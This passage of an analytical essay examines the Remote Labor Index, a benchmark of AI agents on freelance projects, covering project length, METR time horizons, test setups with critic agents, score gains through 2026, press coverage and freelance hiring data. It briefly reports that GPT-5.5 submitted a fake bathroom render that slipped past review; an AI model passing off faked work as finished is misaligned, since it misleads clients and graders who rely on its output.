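| 40 to 80 hours | 10% |
| More than 80 hours | 8% |

Only about one project in twelve took more than two working weeks, but the 18% of projects that took more than 40 hours account for about two thirds of the total hours.

Projects that take longer don't necessarily require more files. Brand and Burnham list the earbuds animations at 60 hours and the apartment project at 22, although the apartment brief calls for far more files. They suspect multimedia work takes people so long because it has many fiddly details.

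The freelancers reported these hours themselves, and the figures cover only 84% of the projects. When a freelancer gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. Longer projects cost more, with a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of hours and price, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic. The correlation is only partly reassuring, because freelancers who estimated their prices may have based them on the hours.

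The distribution also limits how much length could explain. Suppose that length was GPT-5's only problem, that it could do nothing that takes a person more than 7 hours, and that it passed shorter projects as often as it matched professionals on GDPval. Its RLI score would have been

36% × 38.8% ≈ 14%

Its actual score was 1.7%. Even if all four of its successes were on short projects, it passed only four of about 86 short projects, or less than 5%. By the same curve, those 86 took about three and a half hours on average, less than GDPval's tasks. Even on this extreme assumption, project length leaves an eightfold gap unexplained.

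### METR's time horizons

The best evidence that length matters comes from software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take a person more than about 4 hours. METR thinks agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out each one.

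METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it turns such results into a single number. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

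where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so the time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. With b = 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model would succeed on 94% of four-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The fall that METR found in 2025 was somewhat steeper than that.

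The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If those horizons applied to freelance work, the best models would now pass more than half of the RLI, since its median project took 11.5 hours. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which is not very far off.

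In 2025 the time horizon predicted RLI results much less accurately. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and roughly 12% of RLI projects are shorter than that. GPT-5 should have passed at least half of those, or about 14 projects, even if it failed everything longer, but it passed four in total.

METR's own caveats help explain this. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, as the RLI's graders do. Models also did worse on some tasks in the November 2026 update that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable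 Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

Perhaps an agent's horizon for animation or 3D modeling in 2025 was a few minutes, and nearly every RLI project was far longer. Length would then be part of the explanation, but only because agents were so weak at that kind of work. This is hard to test with the October 2025 results, because agents failed almost all the projects, whether short or long. By July 2026, agents were passing enough projects to compare their success on short and long ones.

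### The July 2026 finding

The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI's projects by how long they took humans and compared each model's pass rate across the groups. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The Center therefore concluded that time-horizon analysis does not work for the RLI and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

The Center's explanation is that when projects vary this much, the time one takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can easily try out a real-time game, but agents still can't do either well. Some digital art and coding projects take a person hours, while an agent finishes them in minutes. The Center adds that this pattern may change as models improve.

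Another reason may be that some RLI projects are long partly because the client wants many similar things. METR counts a task as long only if one can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The six furniture layouts for the apartment depend on the same floor plan, but an agent that can draw one can probably draw the others. Such a project takes a person many hours without requiring an equally long chain of dependent steps.

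The finding depends on fairly few successes. Fable 5 passed 38 projects in July, and if hours are available for 84% of them, the comparison can include about 32. The table shows how many projects Fable 5 would be expected to pass under three assumptions if those with known hours were divided into four equal groups of about 50, from shortest to longest. These are calculations, not the Center's results.

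| Typical human time in the group | Steep fall with length | Mild fall | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 19 | 9 | 8 |
| 7.5 hours | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 hours | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 55 hours | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The steep fall follows METR's curve with b = 1. The mild one follows a slope that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured on written tasks from many occupations.

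The July results are good evidence against a fall as steep as the one in software, because a drop from 19 passes to one could hardly look flat. But a drop from nine to seven would be too small to detect. With eight passes out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so chance could easily make a small fall look like a small rise.

Mistakes in the freelancers' hours could also flatten the pattern, because they put some short projects among the long ones and the reverse. Even METR's measured times have this problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For the RLI, suppose that half of the reported hours were wrong by a factor of two or more, in random directions. The variance of the errors would be about 1.06, and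 the slope would shrink to roughly

(1.84 − 1.06) / 1.84 ≈ 42%

of its true size. A steep fall would still be visible, with about 13 passes in the shortest group and four in the longest.

Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty in software too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises steadily outside that range. That plateau can't explain the flat pattern on the RLI, where only about 1% of projects took less than half an hour. But the software evidence is thinner for longer tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January take 8 hours or more, compared with about 60% of RLI projects.

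### Whether the type of work hides an effect of length

Length could still make projects harder within each type of work, even if the overall pass rate doesn't change with length. This would happen if the types of work agents do well also tend to have longer projects. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| Type of work (invented example) | Short projects passed | Long projects passed |
|---|---|---|
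| Coding and digital art | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Music transcription and game testing | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Both together | 16 of 100 (16%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

Within both types of project, the agent does worse on long projects than on short ones. But across all projects combined, it does better on the long ones, because most of them are in coding and digital art, where it is stronger. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

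The Center's examples fit this pattern closely. If agents fail quick music jobs and finish long coding jobs, the difference in the type of work would hide an effect of length. Comparing pass rates by length within each category would show whether length matters, but the RLI is small for that. Its largest category, video and animation, has about 31 projects, and Fable 5 would have passed about five of them at its average rate.

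The MIT study of written tasks by Mertens and colleagues measured how AI success changes with task length. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of answers from 41 models and reported how long each task takes a person. Overall, 60% of the answers were usable without changes. From that level, the success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long. When the researchers analyzed METR's software results in a similar way, success fell four times as steeply with task length, and the decline stayed steep when they left out the shortest tasks.

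They also estimated the effect separately for 22 groups of occupations. In about half of them, longer tasks had clearly lower success rates, and in the rest there was no clear effect. Architecture and engineering had one of the strongest effects. There, making a task ten times as long would lower a 60% success rate to about 52%, compared with about 56% in arts, design and media. So separating the types of work did not reveal a steep fall that the overall estimate had missed. If anything, combining them made length look slightly more important than it was, because occupations with the longest tasks also tended to have lower success rates.

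This evidence applies only partly to the RLI, because the models had to answer in at most 700 words and didn't have to open files, operate software or produce drawings. The average reported time for architecture and engineering tasks is 21 hours, which seems too long for such a short answer, so some workers may have reported the time for a larger job than the one in the prompt. Mertens and colleagues calculate that half of the reported times would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, which they consider implausible.

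An effect this mild would explain very little of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. The median RLI project took nearly three times as long as the median GDPval task. Based on the slope from the written tasks, that difference would lower GPT-5's GDPval score from 38.8% to about 36%. Based on the steep curve from the table above, the score would fall to about 18%, which is still more than ten times its RLI score.

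Other factors can also easily outweigh length. The top score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, even though its tasks were only about 2 hours long.

The July finding applies to newer models, and length may have mattered more in October 2025. The six agents' 25 successes had an average price of about $231, close to the benchmark's median of $200 but well below its average of $633. Because higher-priced projects tend to take more hours, the agents probably did not succeed only on the very shortest projects, but they seem to have completed few or none of the largest. With so few successes, this pattern could be chance. It could also come from how much time the agents had, since an agent that has to stop early is more likely to fail long projects.

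## How the agents were set up, and the scores since 2025

In October 2025, an agent working in Scale AI's desktop scaffold had one hour per project by default. Agents are faster than people at many things, but some steps, such as rendering, take a lot of computing time no matter who starts them. If each of the five earbud clips lasted ten seconds at 24 frames per second, the agent would have 1,200 frames to render. Spending the entire hour on rendering would allow three seconds per frame and leave no time to build the earbuds.

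A model could fail under those conditions even if it knew how to do every step. Researchers call it under-elicitation when a test setup makes a model look less capable than it is. This can also happen when the right software is missing, when the instructions push the model toward the wrong tool, or when an agent stops too early and nothing prompts it to check its work. If the RLI's setup was much worse than those of other benchmarks, part of the gap between their scores comes from the setup rather than the work itself.

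### The setup in October 2025

Mazeika and colleagues used three kinds of scaffold. Manus and ChatGPT agent had their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a remote Linux desktop, where it could take screenshots, use the mouse and keyboard, edit files and run commands. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used OpenHands, a scaffold that works through a command line. (The team also tried a version of Gemini 2.5 made for operating a computer, but it struggled because Google had tuned it for web browsers.)

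The OpenHands agents had three fixed media tools: gpt-image-1 for pictures, tts-1 for speech and a preview version of Veo 3 for video. Their instructions said they should "absolutely use these tools" when a project needed them. That was good advice for a voice-over but worse for an animated advertisement with a company name in it, because Veo was bad at rendering text, as Brand and Burnham point out. The score on such a project depended on Veo's weaknesses as well as the agent's own.

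Agents typically stopped because their time was up or because they treated the work as finished, not because they ran out of money. The average project cost $2.34 to run, less than a tenth of the $30 that Scale Labs gives as the maximum budget, and no run exceeded that maximum.

Mazeika and colleagues tested only GPT-5 in both the command-line and the desktop scaffold. It completed four projects (1.7%) with the command line and two (0.8%) with the desktop, too few to show that the setup had a large effect. The Elo scores were 436 and 431, so a grader comparing the two versions' work would prefer the command-line version about 50.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that models could not yet take full advantage of a desktop, and they published the higher score as GPT-5's main result.

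### Epoch AI's objection, and its reply to itself

In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham argued that the first RLI results probably under-elicited the models. They considered none of the scaffolds a good fit for projects that require CAD drawings, Photoshop files or 3D models. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents on the desktop had to fall back on less capable programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Little of the relevant software came preinstalled, and an agent that wanted more had to spend part of its hour installing it. (The RLI paper mentions the one-hour limit only for the desktop scaffold, while Brand and Burnham describe it as applying to the command-line scaffold too.)

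Their review also contains a good reply to this objection. The benchmark's makers told the reviewers that they had since added software and considerably extended the time limit. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only nine projects, or 3.75%. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from the same company, had completed five in the original setup. Even if the new setup accounts for all four extra projects, it less than doubled the score.

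The objection also doesn't apply directly to the headline figure of 2.5%. Manus achieved that score in its maker's own scaffold, not in one of the two that Brand and Burnham criticize. Most of its work dated from June 2025 and some from September, so the figure describes an agent that was already several months old when the paper came out. But newer versions of Manus did little better. Manus 1.5 also scored 2.5%, and Manus 1.6 Max scored 2.9%, a difference of one project.

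Other benchmarks besides the RLI also had awkward setups. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do too, because the agent has to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage Python software that models already know how to use. They think a plain coding scaffold such as Claude Code would do better. On GDPval, OpenAI tested Claude models through Anthropic's ordinary website. Better scaffolds might have raised the scores on all three benchmarks, so it isn't clear that they would have narrowed the gap much.

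### The setup in July 2026

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had replaced most of the original setup. It now runs each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family, with Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. It changed these scaffolds only by adding a tool for operating programs on a screen.

| | In-house scaffolds, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's desktop scaffold or OpenHands | Claude Code or Codex, with control of a desktop |
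| Time per project | One hour by default | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little preinstalled | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before submission | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second agent |

An agent could also use an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics processor, when a project needed rendering, video encoding or simulation. The applications included Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. They all run on Linux, so agents still had no Photoshop or Fusion 360, and the newer scores may still somewhat understate what the agents can do.

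The Center describes adding a second agent, a critic, as especially useful. The first agent, the worker, does the project. The critic then reviews the result as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking everything against the brief. The worker revises its files, and the two continue until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. With this setup, a larger budget leads to more work on the project. A larger budget alone would not have done so in 2025, because agents stopped long before they reached the limit.

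But a critic can only send back faults it detects. The Center's AI judge, which did a similar job, passed more than twice as much of the newest models' work as people did. The July setup also produced GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render, so either the critic missed the problem or the worker couldn't fix it within the budget. Critics are probably better at detecting faults like an empty file or a missing floor plan, which were common in 2025.

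The larger budgets also make each success more expensive. If Manus cost about as much to run as the average agent in 2025, each of its six accepted projects cost about $94, including all the failed attempts. For Fable 5, 240 projects at the full $150 would cost $36,000, or $947 per accepted project, which is more than the $633 that human professionals charged on average. The true cost was lower because the Center set the limits high enough that not too many projects would reach them, but it has published only the limits, not the average spending.

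### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The table shows the agents that raised the top score from 2.5% to 15.8%, as well as Manus 1.6 Max and the other two models from the July round. The scores come from Scale Labs, which does not date them, so each date in the table is one by which another publication had reported the score.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Reported by | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
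| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | October 2025 | Its maker's own |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 | July 2026 | Its maker's own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | February 2026 | Improved in-house scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | February 2026 | Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | July 2026 | Codex with a critic, up to $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | July 2026 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $150 |

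Luck could explain the rise from six projects to ten, for the same reason it could explain Manus's original lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rise from ten to 38 is too large to be luck.

Several other models did not raise the record. GPT-5.2 scored 2.1% or 2.5%, depending on its effort setting, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* cites Gemini 3 Pro's low score as a sign that progress doesn't follow release dates neatly. That is true of the ranking, but Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects and its predecessor two, too few to show whether Google's models were improving at this work.

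Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government barred people who weren't US citizens from using it three days later, because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. By then the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects, as The Decoder explains. The published figures fit 35 successes:

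35 / 218 ≈ 16.1%

If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 35/240, or 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and that their results were still to come.

The government withdrew its order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Center's current figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240. Presumably the team ran the remaining 22 projects and Fable 5 passed three of them, about the same rate as in the first 218.

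The Center says the frontier "more than quadrupled" in under eight months. The new record is more than six times the 2.5% score, but slightly less than four times the previous record of 4.2%.

The Center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, also calls the trend exponential and says AI performance on economically valuable work is accelerating. The top score did grow faster in 2026. It rose from 2.5% at the end of October to 4.2% in mid-February, a rate that would double it about every five months. From then until early July, it doubled about every two and a half months. But the critic and the larger budgets arrived in the same round as the new models, so they may partly explain the faster growth.

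The highest score reported since July is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November 2026. Hinchcliffe cites the figure from Anthropic. It would be about 99 projects, more than two and a half times as many as Fable 5 completed. Scale Labs does the human grading for the RLI and accepts requests to evaluate models, so Anthropic could have had Fable 5.2 graded in the same way as earlier models. Even then, the size of the improvement would depend on whether Fable 5.2 had similar time, money and software to those models.

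### Better models or a better setup

No published test isolates the effect of the setup by running an October 2025 model, such as GPT-5, in the July 2026 setup, or by running Fable 5 with the old one-hour limit and no critic. The Center writes that the critic "improves results" but gives no figure, and it leaves a careful study of larger budgets to future work. The existing scores can still put rough limits on how much the setup mattered.

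The most useful comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because they had nearly the same setup. Both ran in Claude Code with a critic, the same software and the same time limit, but Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. That difference accounts for 18 of the 32 projects by which the top score rose between October 2025 and July 2026. It is unlikely to be luck, since it would be about 2.5 standard errors even if the two models' successes were unrelated.

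Fable 5 did have three times the budget. The Center raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token (the small units of text that AI companies charge for), and most of its projects needed more than $50 to finish. So at least part of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more work. It is unclear how much additional work the money paid for, but better models probably explain most of those 18 projects.

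The remaining gain of 14 projects, from Manus's six to Opus 4.8's 20, is harder to attribute because both the models and the setup changed. Opus 4.6 completed ten projects in Cowork, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the July setup. If Opus 4.8 was no better than Opus 4.6, the new setup doubled the score. More likely, the newer model accounts for some of the increase. Even if the setup did double every score, Fable 5 would have completed about 19 projects without it, or 7.9%, which is nearly twice the score of Opus 4.6 and three times that of Manus.

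Two other estimates point to an effect of about this size. In 2025, missing and broken files were so common that avoiding all of them might have doubled Manus's score, and a critic should be good at catching them. On UpBench, a freelancer's feedback raised GPT-5's completion rate by a factor of 1.7. Neither estimate measures the July setup directly. UpBench's jobs were simpler and its critics were people, and even a very good critic won't lead an agent to fix every broken file. As a rough guess, the better setup may have doubled the scores and better models may have tripled them.

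That split assumes that a good setup helps all models equally, which is probably wrong, because a desktop with 30 applications is only useful to an agent that can operate them. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports that the best models scored about 30% in July 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks on a computer desktop, and that recent ones score about 75%. The models of October 2025 would therefore have had much more trouble with Blender or Kdenlive than those of July 2026, no matter how many hours they had.

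Newer agents still fail at many tasks in desktop software. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, half of which take a person more than about an hour and a half. When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. So even in July 2026, agents probably used some of the software on the RLI desktop poorly.

Stronger agents may also get more out of a larger budget. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably improved their results when they had more money. This is only indirect evidence about freelance projects, because FrontierML agents spent the money on data and computing power for training other models, while the RLI budget pays for the agent's own work. If the pattern is similar, $50 and a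 critic would have helped GPT-5 less than they helped GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's result limits how much a better setup could have helped GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-5.5, a later and stronger model from the same company, scored 6.3% on the RLI with up to 24 hours, a critic and all the added software. GPT-5 would almost certainly not have scored higher under the same conditions, so a better setup could have raised its score from 1.7% to 6.3% at most. Its score of 38.8% on GDPval would still have been six times as high. GPT-5.5's score is uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3.8% to 10.1%, but even if GPT-5 had reached the top of that range, it would have done nearly four times as well on GDPval as on the RLI.

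## How news reports set the result against claims of job replacement

In the months after the benchmark's launch, reporters cited the 2.5% figure against predictions that AI would soon take people's jobs. When the score jumped in July 2026, commentators cited the same benchmark in support of such predictions. Freelancers in the work most exposed to AI had been losing contracts relative to other freelancers since the release of ChatGPT, long before any agent could complete more than a few RLI projects.

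### The coverage in late 2025 and early 2026

WIRED covered the RLI under the headline "AI Agents Are Terrible Freelance Workers", and other outlets took up the story. In *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actual Online Freelance Work*, published on the technology site Futurism, Landymore quoted from WIRED's interviews with two of the people behind the RLI. Landymore called the results "damning" and contrasted them with company leaders' eagerness to cut staff and embrace AI. Landymore also cited OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and described GPT-5 as nowhere close. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-5 met this definition, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the model a significant step toward that goal.

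Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) contrasted the score with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It paraphrased him as saying that AI might eliminate as many as half of white-collar jobs within a few years, but his 2025 warning was about entry-level office jobs, a much smaller group. The article also contrasted the result with the future that Microsoft and Salesforce were advertising, in which agents do most daily office tasks and employees supervise them.

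The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* suggests that readers mention the study the next time someone tells them AI will replace all remote workers within five years.

In January 2026, The Washington Post quoted Jason Hausenloy, one of the RLI's researchers, who said that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find*, the Post set the RLI result against predictions that computers alone could soon do many kinds of human work. It also cited a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which about three quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. The Post added that, according to economic data, AI had largely not replaced workers so far.

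The table shows whether three of these reports gave readers the context they needed to interpret the score.

| Report | Claim it answered | Mentions GDPval | Mentions the kinds of work left out | Mentions rising Elo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landymore | Companies can replace staff with AI | No | No | No |
| Tech Brew | AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs in a few years | No | No | No |
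| UNU | AI will replace all remote workers within five years | No | Yes, but misleadingly | Yes |

Leaving out GDPval matters most in Tech Brew's report, because Amodei's warning was about office work. On GDPval, which covers much of that work, the best model nearly matched professionals. Tech Brew says that agents have mastered benchmarks of basic office tasks, but it doesn't name any or give a score. The RLI consists mostly of media and design work, so it is weak evidence for or against the replacement of junior office workers.

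UNU is right that the researchers left out project management and work that requires live contact with people. But its conclusion that the 2.5% is "for the easy stuff" ignores that they also left out most writing, because AI could already do a lot of it. Manus had a higher Elo score than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it did most of its work before they came out. UNU's account of the scores, in which newer models are climbing and Manus leads with older models behind it, is therefore misleading.

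### Forecasts and present ability

The RLI score can refute claims about what agents could do in October 2025. For example, it is strong evidence that a manager who replaced an animator with an agent that autumn was wrong to expect equally good work. But most of the claims that reporters chose to answer were forecasts.

The forecasts also had very different deadlines. A few weeks before the RLI came out, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. Amodei's own forecast is that, soon after 2027, AI may do nearly every task better than nearly any person. Both forecasts are consistent with agents doing poorly at freelance work in 2025.

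A low score does show how far agents would have to improve. Take UNU's five years, and suppose that agents had to reach an automation rate of 50% in that time. That is 20 times the original 2.5%, or

log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings

which works out at one doubling every 14 months. The top score actually rose more than sixfold in the first eight months or so, although a better test setup contributed to that. The 2.5% was therefore a poor reason to dismiss a five-year forecast. (Even then, half of the projects would not mean half of remote workers.)

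Mantas Mazeika, one of the RLI's researchers, was more careful than most of the coverage. He told Tech Brew by email that agents could not currently automate people's jobs, but that things could look very different in five years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) also distinguished what AI can do now from what it may do later. It noted that AI was still failing at more than 95% of freelance projects, which might seem at odds with Amodei's forecast, but cited METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at something to almost always succeeding within a few years.

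### Common misreadings of the figure

UNU and Scale AI both describe the result as a 97.5% failure rate. The number is correct, but some of the rejected work may have been usable, because graders could reject a project for a single serious fault. On GDPval, experts considered most of GPT-5's losing work usable. The RLI's graders did not record how much of the rejected work a freelancer could have reused, but the share was probably lower than on GDPval, since many deliverables had missing parts or broken files.

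Some reports confused projects with tasks. Briefly's *The best AI agents are terrible freelancers*, an extract from a ZDNET article, says agents can automate less than 3% of the tasks required from an average independent contractor. Contractors also find clients, agree on prices and answer emails, none of which the RLI measured. The word "jobs" can mislead readers in the other direction. The Decoder reported in a July 2026 headline that agents could complete 16% of freelance jobs. This is accurate, since a job in freelancing is one piece of contract work, but someone who sees only the headline could easily think that 16% of freelancers were now replaceable.

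Landymore's article also differs from the RLI paper on the top agent's earnings, giving $1,810 where the paper and Scale AI's launch post give $1,720. The higher figure may come from an early draft. Both amounts are a little over 1% of the $143,991 that the human professionals charged, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Outdated scores are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's summary of the RLI puts scores in the low single-digit percentages, which was true until the July 2026 results. MIT FutureTech's "95%+" was up to date when it appeared, since the best published score in April was 4.2%. The Washington Post reported that the tests dated from October and that the researchers planned to update them. Anyone who repeats the 2.5% without a date now understates the best agents' score by a factor of at least six.

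### How the makers used the result

The two organizations behind the RLI drew different lessons from it. Scale AI wrote in its launch post that the data did not support the fear of "imminent, widespread automation", and that the immediate effect of AI would be to help workers rather than replace them. The first claim is reasonable if "imminent" means within months. The RLI can't support the second, because its agents worked alone and nobody measured whether they made a freelancer faster.

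Upwork's tests are better evidence for augmentation, since GPT-5 completed many more UpBench jobs after a freelancer gave it written feedback. In VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners but fail*, Upwork's chief technology officer, Andrew Rabinovich, saw the results as support for a future in which people and AI work together. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, and Scale AI pays skilled people to train AI models. Both companies may be right that human expertise will stay valuable, but they also have a commercial reason to expect it.

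Scale AI had been saying much the same before it had this evidence. In March 2025, *Scale AI Field CTO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reported that the company wanted people to know their jobs were probably not at risk. The company cited AI's weak results on its tests in fields such as law, finance and education.

The Center for AI Safety put more emphasis on agents' improvement. In its AI Safety Newsletter, it wrote of the launch results that agents "fully automate very few work projects, but are improving". In July 2026 the Center wrote that the rise to 15.8% directly shows how quickly remote work is being automated. That claim is too strong because the RLI covers an unusual mix of work and the Center introduced a better setup in the same round of tests.

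Later that month, the Center for AI Safety connected the score to layoffs. Its *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) announced an online tool that combines job cuts attributed to AI with average salaries to estimate the loss per person in each US state. The announcement cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. It then gives the RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, and says that the conversations about job loss and about AI's ability to do human work are converging. The Center acknowledges that the dashboard does not account for new jobs, productivity gains or people who find other work, and that economists disagree about which effect will be larger.

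The two numbers are less closely related than the announcement implies. No RLI score published in the first half of 2026 was above 4.2%, so companies that cut jobs in those months were not responding to a 15.8% score. Some may have been using AI in ways the RLI doesn't measure, or acting on what they expected AI to do. Others may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Landymore observed in 2025 that AI-related firings were continuing despite the agents' poor results. The announcement's example is a software engineer who earned $90,000 or more, but software makes up only a small part of the RLI.

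Like Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety held its view before it had the scores it now cites. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, from earlier in 2026, called it plausible that over 20% of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area would be laid off that year.

Clark also read the July results as a sign of large effects on employment, and asked what will happen to online work when the score reaches 80%. He accepts that people will invent new tasks that AI can't do, but says he is betting that AI will gain economically useful abilities faster than people can find such tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model had just set the record. The RLI can track the growth in AI's abilities, but it doesn't measure how quickly people find new work.

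### What happened to demand for freelance work

Hiring records show what clients did while the agents' scores were still very low. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who started at least one contract in 2022. The data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

The researchers gave each freelancer's line of work an exposure score. It is based on the share of tasks that a person could do in half the time or less, at the same quality, with help from a language model. Translation has the highest exposure, and audio and music production has none. They then compared how the number of contracts changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

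log(1 + contracts) = β + ρE + λPost + θ(E × Post) + error

E is the exposure score, rescaled so that translation is 1 and audio production is 0. Post is 0 before the last quarter of 2022 and 1 from then on. λ captures changes that affected everyone on the site, and θ captures the extra change for the most exposed work. The estimate of θ is −0.0725, which means

e^(−0.0725) − 1 ≈ −7.0%

Freelancers in the most exposed work got about 7% fewer contracts than they would have if their work had followed the same path as unexposed work. The percentage is approximate because more than half of freelancers' quarterly contract counts were zero, so the researchers had to add one to each count before taking the logarithm. In the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, the difference was 9.6%.

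These figures compare the two ends of the scale. The average freelancer's exposure is a little under a third of a translator's, so the same formula gives a relative fall of about 2.3% over the whole period and 3.1% in the last four quarters. The estimates don't show whether the total number of contracts on Upwork rose or fell.

The true effect could be larger, because freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the data and may have lost the most work. It could also be smaller, because some of the lost contracts may have gone to newcomers, whom the study leaves out. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers and reported that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. If many of the newcomers chose translation or writing, established freelancers in those fields would have lost contracts even if demand had not fallen.

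An earlier study found a bigger drop, with postings for easily automated work falling by 21% relative to manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The study used 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. It counted jobs that clients advertised, while Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts won by established freelancers. Work lost by new freelancers may explain much of the difference.

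More recent market figures are consistent with this. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. The data company Vollna found that postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. A fall this broad probably has causes besides AI, such as weaker client spending. The steeper fall in entry-level projects more strongly suggests an effect of AI, although clients also tend to try fewer beginners when they are spending less.

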